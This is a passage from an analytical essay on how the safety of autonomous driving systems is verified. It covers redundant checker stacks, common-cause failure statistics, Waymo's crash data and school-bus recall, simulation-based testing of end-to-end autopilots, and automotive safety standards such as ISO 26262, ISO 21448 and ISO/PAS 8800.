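NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in its CLA, runs an end-to-end network for the core driving and a classical stack in parallel. NVIDIA says the classical stack adds redundancy and "safety guardrails", and another of its announcements says the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. Neither description explains how the car chooses between the two stacks. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which according to NVIDIA's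 Sarah Tariq is usually the network's. If this is accurate, the classical stack also proposes paths of its own, and weighing comfort against safety is a weaker safeguard than letting the classical stack veto unsafe paths. RoboHorizon also reports that everything runs on a single chip, so a hardware fault might affect both stacks. These details will matter more in the new S-Class, which also combines the two stacks. NVIDIA calls that car "L4-ready", meaning prepared for driving without human supervision.

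In its August 2026 post, Waymo describes its validation layer as independent and "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not say in this post or its December 2025 post how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often it misses a dangerous one, or what the car does after a rejection.

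It is also unclear how independent the layer is, because the World Decoder in Waymo's model produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on these signals, a single decoder error could affect both the trajectory and the check. Waymo does not say whether the layer has its own perception.

### Mistakes that the planner and the checker share

A checker can't protect a cyclist who hasn't been detected, so *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) proposes a separate monitor for perception. But a second perception system helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the first at the same time, as *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes in its comparison of checker designs.

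Suppose the planner's perception misses the cyclist in one encounter in 1,000, and so does the checker's. If the misses are independent, both systems miss her in one encounter in a million. But a van that blocks the view may affect both. Let p be the miss rate of each system, and β the share of its misses that come from conditions in which both systems miss her. Then

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

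| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss, per million encounters | Reduction compared with one system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 1 per cent | 11 | 91-fold |
| 10 per cent | 101 | 10-fold |
| 50 per cent | 500 | 2-fold |
| All | 1,000 | None |

When 10 per cent of misses have a common cause, developers gain almost nothing by reducing the others. Halving them in both systems lowers the total only from 100.8 to 100.2 per million. Making the car slow down near parked vans, or adding a sensor that can detect what is behind them, would help more.

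Mobileye says that because it separates its camera subsystem from its radar and lidar subsystem, the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two miss rates (first row of the table). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* goes further and claims that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. Mobileye's safety page and its summary of the guardian scheme give no measured rate of joint failures.

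An example from BMW's framework shows how much less testing a developer needs if sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues consider three sensors that miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 test encounters. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the combined system would take around 100,000 encounters.

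Now suppose that heavy spray blinds two of the sensors once in 10,000 encounters. The failure rate is then about ten times as high, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such spray. The sample is therefore too small to show that the sensors fail together, even though it is large enough to estimate each sensor's miss rate.

Stricter targets make this harder. In another of their examples, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane, and the system must fail to avoid it in no more than one in two million such scenes. If the sensors fail independently and the system uses a two-out-of-three vote, each sensor could miss the vehicle in about one in 2,450 scenes, a rate developers can test. But a shared cause of failure would have to be rarer than one in two million scenes, and tests of individual sensors can't establish that.

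Werling and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that rain both shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. They look for such factors with planned experiments, and use invented data to show how easily engineers can overlook one. In the data, the angle of the stopped vehicle affects detection only when the car is travelling fast. Changing one factor at a time missed this effect in 100 experiments, while testing every combination of factors found it in 96. The method is sensible, but it only covers the factors that engineers think to test.

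A more radical solution keeps learned perception out of the checker. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that detects obstacles from lidar with software that developers can verify. It also shows that feeding the outputs of earlier learned components into this layer would break the safety guarantee. The design still uses lane detections to judge which obstacles are critical. This reduces unnecessary caution but slightly raises the risk when all the learned inputs fail. A layer like this can detect a solid object ahead, but lidar can't show whether a traffic light is red.

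Systems with different architectures may also make different mistakes. In *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024), a modular stack drove a research vehicle while an end-to-end network checked it. The network predicted one of four danger levels, and the system raised an alarm if the level rose and the modular stack did not slow down. In one test, the modular stack failed to react correctly when a partly hidden pedestrian entered the road. The network detected the danger, and a safety driver intervened. But when the car overtook a parked vehicle, the network's trajectory stayed in the middle of the lane, which could have caused a false alarm.

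Kaljavesi and colleagues present selected scenes but no failure rates, so their test shows only that such a checker can help. The two systems were also not fully independent, because both used the same camera and lidar data, and some of the bounding boxes used to train the network came from the modular stack's perception. The network may therefore have learned to miss some of the same objects as the modular stack.

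An end-to-end planner without an object list could even have an advantage here, because its developer can't save money by sharing the planner's list with the checker.

### Needless braking

A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe trajectory in a million, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. The driver behind may not expect this, so Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary hard braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement.

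Adding sensors can increase unnecessary braking. Mobileye calculates that braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a need for it triples unnecessary braking, according to *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* in Driving Vision News. BMW's two-out-of-three rule is a compromise, because no single sensor can trigger or prevent braking on its own. Comparing two complete descriptions of the scene is harder. *The Safety Shell* warns that different perception systems disagree in many harmless ways, and that each disagreement can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle.

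Developers can loosen the checker's limits, but it will then accept a larger number of dangerous trajectories. Uber made a similar choice before the Tempe crash, when it delayed emergency braking by a second because of false alarms.

### Validating a learned checker

Developers can verify a hand-written distance rule much as they would any other short program. A learned checker needs statistical evidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 unsafe trajectories, developers need to test it on about 3,000 independent examples of them, and it has to reject every one.

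A good planner seldom produces such examples, so developers have to create most of them artificially, and these may be easier to recognise than the planner's real mistakes. A retrained planner may also make new kinds of mistakes, so P(A | U) can rise even if the checker stays the same. If developers train the planner to satisfy the checker, the planner may learn to produce trajectories that the checker wrongly accepts. Test results for a learned checker are therefore valid only for the planner whose mistakes it was tested on.

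Waymo's onboard checker combines fixed constraints with learned methods, but Waymo does not explain in its posts which decisions follow fixed rules. If a rule alone can reject a plan that would cause a collision, a developer can verify that rule separately, but a learned component that interprets the scene for the rule needs its own safety evidence.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback is usually meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop on the hard shoulder (an example from *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). If there is no shoulder, the car may have to stop in a motorway lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind. Stopping on a railway crossing could be worse than continuing with a doubtful trajectory. The fallback therefore also needs perception and planning, and fog that causes errors in the planner may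 affect the fallback too.

The switch itself can fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes the handover between redundant systems as a source of complexity and new failures that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. For instance, a checker whose decision flips every few frames could make the car alternate between passing the van and stopping behind it.

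BMW's system has an easier task because it drives slowly in traffic jams and can ask a human driver to take over. Werling and colleagues also say that designers can restrict what a system does instead of adding more safety measures. In one example, they advise against offering automatic lane changes because the sensors seem unlikely to meet the required failure rate. A driverless taxi in a city has no driver to take over and can't avoid lane changes.

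### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and past its left side, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the state, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

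Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

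The recall report does not mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether these cars had the layer that Waymo later described, whether the layer included a rule about school buses, or whether it received wrong information about the buses. The report does show that whatever checks the cars had did not prevent the illegal passes. If the layer was running and covered this law, it must have failed repeatedly.

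Waymo also states in the report that the sensors and systems for avoiding collisions remained fully functional. A checker that tested only for collisions could have approved all of these trajectories. To reject them, it would have needed a rule about school buses and a reliable way to detect the lights or the stop arm. Later Waymo recalls involved a flooded road and driving at speed in freeway construction zones. A checker that considered only other road users could miss these problems too.

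Another illegal pass, after the software update, had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed it. The NTSB does not mention an onboard checker here either. A checker that relied on the assistant's answer would have made the same mistake as the planner, but one that could overrule the assistant might leave the car stuck whenever it wrongly detected a school bus.

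## How much can tests of the whole vehicle prove?

Counting crashes doesn't require knowledge of a car's software, so a million miles without an injury is equally good evidence for a modular stack, a hybrid or a single network. Crash counts also include harm that occurs while every module meets its contract, which module tests can't measure. But serious crashes are rare, so collecting enough evidence takes a very large number of miles.

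### How many miles?

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−Fn). A tester can claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F if a car with rate F would have had a chance of only 1 − C of driving that far without a fatal crash. Solving e^(−Fn) = 1 − C for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

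According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the usual target is the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence (C = 0.95), the distance that must be driven without a death, n, is 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Even then, the tester could claim only that the car is no worse than the average driver.

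Showing that a car is 20 per cent better than human drivers takes far more driving. Over n miles, human drivers would have about Fn fatal crashes and the better system 0.8Fn, with a typical random variation of √(0.8Fn). The gap of 0.2Fn exceeds 1.645 times this variation, the usual threshold for 95 per cent confidence, once Fn reaches 54, which takes about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

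Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rate with that of human drivers. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury. If Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles without such a crash, that would be evidence that its rate is lower, and the fleet now drives that far in less than a month.

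### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals in the table are exact Poisson intervals for the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, and they don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

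| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 | 85 to 99 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 | 77 to 85 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 | 79 to 85 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 | 84 to 97 |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 | 74 to 94 |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and annual mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for reported injuries. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't make this correction to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so they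 probably understate its advantage.

Other choices could favour Waymo. A crash counts as serious only if police record it as serious, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. If three of these cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent. The comparison also doesn't account for the time of day, and the human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says that to compare itself with sober, attentive drivers it would need their mileage, which nobody has. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used a stricter benchmark, drivers of recent car models, and still found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

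The percentage reductions depend on the crash rate of local human drivers as well as on Waymo's own. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. Yet the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, because the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. The rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent below it. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35 per cent,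 but this figure includes crashes that caused property damage alone, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's figure for injuries. IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police.

Apart from such checks, Waymo did most of the analysis itself. Its researchers published an earlier version in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI agrees that outsiders should ideally do more of this work, but he could think of no obvious information about its crashes that Waymo should release and hasn't.

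The group Impact NYC claims Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. None of the five areas in Waymo's data is in New York, so a comparison with New York drivers mixes the effect of the driver with that of the city. Waymo's count also includes only three serious crashes, so the result would depend heavily on how each side defines "serious".

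Quartz (2026) reports another reservation, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's record therefore supports claims only about this operational design domain. The record also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The federal crash reports that Waymo uses rarely include such incidents, or cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

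Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but this doesn't settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation assumes no fatal crashes over that distance, and the national death rate it uses includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Why Tesla's record isn't comparable

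Tesla sells a supervised driving system and runs a driverless taxi service. It publishes its own figures for miles between collisions for the supervised system. IIHS reports that companies other than Waymo don't publish mileage for their driverless cars. Outsiders can count the crashes these companies report but can't calculate their crash rates.

A supervised car's crash rate measures the driver and the system together. Let r be the rate at which the system makes mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody corrected them, and m the share of those mistakes that the driver fails to correct. The crash rate from the system's mistakes is r · m. If a system makes one such mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99 per cent of them, the car crashes once per million miles. A driverless system that makes one such mistake per million miles has the same crash rate, but the supervised car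 would crash 100 times as often without its driver.

The driver can also make the combination less safe, because monitoring is monotonous and, as IIHS notes, many people trust these systems too much. Drivers choose when to switch the system on and may avoid using it on difficult streets. A good record for Tesla's supervised system, which Dutch regulators have approved for use with an attentive driver, would therefore be evidence only about supervised driving.

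Tesla could provide better evidence about the system itself by publishing how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't, which it would need a simulator to work out.

### What simulation adds

Closed-loop simulation reduces the mileage by separating how often a dangerous situation occurs from how well the car handles it. For a list of situations s,

crashes per mile = Σₛ (occurrences of s per mile) · P(crash | s)

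Developers can estimate the first factor from road logs and the second in the simulator. Suppose a cyclist comes out from behind a van once in 10,000 miles, and the developer will accept one such collision per billion miles. The car may hit the cyclist in no more than one in 100,000 encounters. The developer needs about 300,000 simulated encounters without a collision to support this with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the same claim on the road would take about 3 billion miles without such a collision.

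The developer still has to show that the car would behave the same way in reality, for example by comparing simulated encounters with staged ones on a test track. Suppose the car avoids the cyclist in 300 different encounters, both in simulation and on the track. This shows with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator wrongly predicts a safe outcome in fewer than one in 100 encounters. Even with the 300,000 simulated runs, the developer can then show only that the real collision rate is below about one in 100, because the simulator's error could be 1,000 times as large as the rate the developer wants to establish.

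Developers can learn more from each pair by comparing distances instead of outcomes. If the simulated gap between the car and the cyclist is nearly always within 0.2 metres of the real one, then a simulated gap of 2 metres is good evidence that the real car would miss her. But this assumes that developers can infer how rare large errors are from the small ones. A detector that recognises every simulated cyclist but fails when the sun is low would produce a few very large errors, and 300 track tests on cloudy days would not reveal them.

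Simulation also covers only the situations on the list. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. Waymo reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These situations are worth testing because people died in them, but they don't include crashes that only an automated car would cause.

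### Tests of four end-to-end autopilots

Few studies have tested end-to-end and modular systems in the same closed-loop tests. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four research systems this way in the CARLA simulator for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*. MILE's network outputs control commands, while InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive output trajectories. InterFuser also has a separate safety module that adjusts the speed to avoid other road users, which makes it a hybrid.

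Their method, CCTest, creates situations that are as hard as possible but still leave the car a safe option. At a yield sign, the car can wait for an arriving vehicle or cross ahead of it. Crossing is safe if

xₐ ≥ v · T

where xₐ is the distance of the arriving vehicle from the junction, v its speed and T the time that the autopilot needs to clear the junction. The car also needs room to stop on the far side. Li and colleagues measured how each autopilot accelerates and brakes, calculated the critical distances and tested values around them. Because a safe option always exists, and the same autopilot drives the arriving vehicle, they attribute any crash to the autopilot. They ran each test five times, since CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same scene.

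Their tables contain the following results for some of the tests:

| Autopilot and test | Unsafe runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, merging at 4 m/s | 88 of 815 | Collisions |
| InterFuser, yield sign, starting from rest with the other car within 15 metres | 375 of 375 | Collisions, blockages, or both cars in the junction at once |
| LMDrive, traffic lights | 150 of 150 | Failed to clear the junction in time, blocked it or left its route |
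| LMDrive, lane change | 0 of 1,120 | Never changed lanes |
| Transfuser, traffic lights | 0 of 140 | Always stopped |

The two rows without unsafe runs are weak evidence of good driving. LMDrive stayed behind a stationary vehicle even when the next lane was clear for 520 metres. Transfuser's top speed was 4 m/s, too slow to clear the junction before the cross traffic got a green light, so stopping was its only safe option.

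InterFuser and MILE were also safe in nearly all their runs at traffic lights, but Li and colleagues found on closer inspection that both autopilots would cross on red. In CCTest's runs, the light had just turned yellow and there was enough time to cross, so an autopilot that ignored traffic lights could pass.

The CARLA Leaderboard, a standard benchmark with longer routes, did reveal this fault, with MILE running up to 1.71 red lights per kilometre. But the Leaderboard found no collisions during merging for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, although CCTest found them for all three. The Leaderboard's score is also a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each incident, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. An autopilot that completes the route but runs two red lights therefore scores 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5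 it would get for hitting a pedestrian. Other simulated vehicles were at fault in 25 of 104 collisions in ordinary traffic, but the Leaderboard deducted points for those as well.

Li and colleagues had previously tested four modular autopilots with CCTest: Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They conclude that the modular and end-to-end systems have "comparable overall failure rates" in critical situations. Both groups often broke the rules at yield signs and did best at merging. But three of the modular autopilots could wait safely at a yield sign, which none of the end-to-end systems did reliably, and none of the four left the road while merging, as Transfuser and LMDrive did.

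The most important difference for verification is how far a test result generalises. If a car that passes a hard test always passes the easier versions, one test can stand in for many. All four end-to-end autopilots broke this pattern in at least one type of situation, failing a test despite passing a harder one. InterFuser, for example, sometimes crashed with more free road ahead than it had in runs it completed safely. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo broke the pattern. Testers would therefore have to run many more of the easier tests on the end-to-end systems.

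Eight autopilots are too few to show that architecture caused these differences. The end-to-end systems were research prototypes with top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, and they differed in training data and sensors as well as design. The results are weak evidence about the systems that Waymo, Tesla or Wayve use, though the test for inconsistent behaviour would work on any of them.

### After a software update

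The mileage formula assumes that the crash rate stays constant. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the inference holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Developers of self-driving cars change their software often, so they need to justify counting miles driven with earlier versions.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because smaller samples would give less precise results. The pooled record shows whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but not whether the latest version is as safe as earlier ones. Comparing successive totals gives a rough check on recent releases. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a reduction in injury crashes of 82 per cent for the first 220 million miles, up to the end of March. Three months and 51 million miles later, the cumulative reduction was still 82 per cent. If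 the benchmark and the method stayed the same, the reduction in those three months alone was roughly 80 to 85 per cent, allowing for rounding, so no widely used release in that period can have made injury crashes much more common across the fleet.

A rise in serious crashes would be harder to notice. At its current mileage, Waymo can expect about 2.3 serious crashes a year. If an update doubled the rate, the expected number would be 4.5, a difference that might easily be due to chance.

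This evidence also arrives after the release. Before it, a developer has to argue from the old version, and the architecture matters again. Let D be the event that the two versions drive differently in an encounter. Then

P(new version causes harm) ≤ P(old version causes harm) + P(D) · P(new version causes harm | D)

Suppose the developer of a modular stack replaces only the detector, and its output changes in one in 1,000 encounters. If the other modules always respond to the same input in the same way, the car drives exactly as before in the other 999. The developer can then concentrate testing on the encounters in which the output changes. If 3,000 of these cause no harm, the update adds at most one harmful encounter per million, with 95 per cent confidence. Retraining a whole network will probably change the trajectory at least slightly in every encounter. The probability of a change,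 P(D), is then close to 1, so supporting the same claim requires 3 million harmless encounters.

A modular stack achieves this thousandfold saving only in the best case. A retrained detector may move every box by a few centimetres, and then P(D) is close to 1 for the modular stack too, unless the developer can show that the planner's response to such small shifts is harmless. A new planner may drive differently everywhere. The developer of an end-to-end system can freeze most of the network and retrain a small part, but even that can affect every trajectory. With either design, the new version may also get into situations that the old one avoided. If it passes closer to parked vans, for example, the old logs contain too few examples of what happens next.

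Changing one part can still invalidate the evidence that matters. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses illegally in 2025 introduced a new prediction method. Even if nothing else had changed, the earlier version's record of stopping for school buses would no longer have been evidence that the new version would stop.

### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the twelve acceptance criteria the company uses to decide whether it is ready to release a safety-relevant software update, expand into a new area or introduce a new vehicle. Together, the criteria are supposed to establish that the system meets its stated requirements and performs well where Waymo will use it. They also cover how Waymo mitigates known risks and monitors for new ones.

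The methods behind the criteria cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and Waymo's operations. A release therefore needs evidence about components, such as whether the brakes and sensors meet their specifications, and about the whole car, such as how often it crashes in simulation. A steering committee and a safety board check that the remaining risk is within targets Waymo set in advance. After the release, Waymo checks its predictions against its crash record.

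This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of evidence. But Waymo calls the process a "holistic analysis", and its announcement gives no targets or results for any release. So outsiders can't tell how much updating a component reduces Waymo's confidence in its older miles, or whether good results in simulation can make up for a weak component test.

The school-bus fault got through whatever review Waymo applied. It caused no known collisions, so checking crash rates after the release would have missed it too. To catch a similar fault, monitoring has to count traffic violations as well as crashes.

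## What do the safety standards assume about a system's structure?

Waymo's readiness criteria use evidence about both the components and the whole car, and the safety standards for road vehicles make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even when systems work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and UL 4600 sets out what belongs in the safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor. None of them bans end-to-end driving, but some rely much more than others on parts that engineers can specify and test separately. Applying all four to one requirement, that the car must not hit a pedestrian crossing at night, shows how they differ.

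### ISO 26262: faults in specified parts

Under ISO 26262, engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. They rate each one for severity S (1 to 3), exposure E (1 to 4) and controllability C (1 to 3), where a high C means that people could rarely avoid the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. The standard gives the levels in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B and 7 gives ASIL A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

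A collision at city speed can kill the pedestrian, so S is 3. A driverless taxi may spend more than a tenth of its time driving at night, so E is 4, and nobody on board can brake, so C is 3. The sum is 10 and the level is D. For a driver assistance system, developers could rate C as 2 if they showed that at least 90 per cent of drivers would avoid the collision. The sum would then be 9 and the level would be C. The ratings depend on the vehicle and its use, so they are the same for any architecture.

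The architecture matters in the next step, when engineers break the safety goal into requirements and allocate these to elements of the system, down to software units, the smallest parts they can test alone. Each requirement inherits the goal's level. In a modular stack, the requirements can be contracts for the detector, predictor and planner, like those for the cyclist behind the van. Engineers then test the units, the combined parts and finally the vehicle. If a unit discards low-confidence boxes, they can test it with confidence values just above and below the threshold and check that the tests execute every branch of its code.

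That last check is almost useless for a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so processing a single image may execute nearly all of it, whether or not the network can recognise a pedestrian. A modular stack has this problem in every learned module. A single end-to-end network has it all the way from the camera to the trajectory, and as the only remaining unit, it inherits the safety goal.

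ISO 26262 also requires freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element can't spread to another and violate a safety requirement there. Without evidence of this, developers must build all the elements that run together to the highest level among them. In a modular stack, the software that shows passengers the surrounding traffic can have its own protected memory and computing time, so developers can build it under QM. In a jointly trained network, the layers that respond to pedestrians may also help make lane changes smooth. Developers can't isolate the two functions from each other, so level D applies to the whole network.

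### The 2017 analysis

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how machine learning fits the standard's first edition. The standard's software part lists 75 development techniques, 34 of them for units. About 40 per cent of the unit techniques, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply to a learned component at all. Others carried over well. For example, engineers can test boundary values without looking inside a component, and they can inject faults into a network by cutting connections or changing weights at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged belonged to the lower integrity levels, so they are less useful for the pedestrian requirement.

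The standard also assumes that engineers can fully specify what each component should do, which is impossible for a pedestrian detector. Salay and colleagues proposed partial specifications, such as the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. Software could use this rule to reject some false detections, but it wouldn't help when the detector misses a real pedestrian in the dark.

They had a more fundamental objection to end-to-end driving. Using PilotNet as their example, they argued that an end-to-end network has no unit level in the usual sense. Even if researchers found parts with distinct functions inside it, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them. They recommended that ISO allow machine learning only within components. The objection is convincing for PilotNet but weaker for UniAD, whose tracker still tracks objects after retraining, although the queries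 it passes on may change.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 report, took the more practical approach of adapting the software requirements one by one for components trained by supervised learning, but it describes the understanding of safe machine learning as "still in its infancy". The second edition of ISO 26262, published the same year, did not include the proposed restriction, and Pitale and colleagues note that it still lacks guidance specific to AI.

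### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers dangers that arise even when the camera, computer and code all work as specified, such as a network failing to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothes. The cause may be an insufficiency in the specification, like Uber's rule that gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, or in performance, like a detector whose range is too short at night. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as dark clothes, glare from oncoming headlights or a wet road that lengthens the braking distance.

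The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its operational design domain. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that any they haven't found are rare enough.

The architecture makes only a moderate difference to testing known scenarios. Developers of a modular stack can test the detector on pedestrians in dark clothes and the predictor on people pushing bicycles. Developers of a single network can derive the same cases from accident reports and knowledge of the road, then test the whole car on a track or in a closed-loop simulator. They have to run more combinations, but they can tell whether the car passed without knowing how the network works.

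Unknown scenarios are harder because developers first have to notice that something went wrong. Suppose a fleet has met 200,000 pedestrians crossing at night, and engineers have sorted the system's mistakes by cause. A standard statistical estimate, due to Good and Turing, gives the probability that the next encounter will involve a new cause:

P(new cause) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of encounters and N₁ the number of causes that have appeared exactly once. With 20 such causes, the estimate is one in 10,000. It assumes that the encounters are independent and that the software and the roads stay the same.

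Engineers can count every late detection in a modular stack, including the many that did no harm, but with a single network they can count only the encounters in which the car drove badly. That second count is closer to the risk that matters, but it includes far fewer events, so the engineers learn more slowly which conditions cause trouble. The two counts also measure different things, so an assessor shouldn't conclude from the single network's lower figure that it is safer.

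ISO 21448 covers the verification of sensing, planning and actuation separately before the integrated system, which suits a modular stack. But developers can apply its central method, the search for triggering conditions, to any design. The standard's bigger weakness is that it is vague. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024) summarises a seminar where safety experts found it ambiguous for assessing machine learning and said that it gives no guidance on how much residual risk is acceptable.

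### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements and data for AI elements

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and ISO 21448 for those that perform inadequately. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to its introduction, AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project, and the document helps them derive safety requirements, manage data, test the AI system and monitor it in use. It leaves the hazard analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083, the 2025 specification for complete automated driving systems. An annex to ISO/TS 5083 applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, and Pitale and colleagues find the AI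 guidance in the two documents largely consistent.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a worked example that derives requirements for a stop-sign detector, starting from the number of signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles and taking into account the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs, the car's speed and its worst braking performance. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and a further requirement limits false detections.

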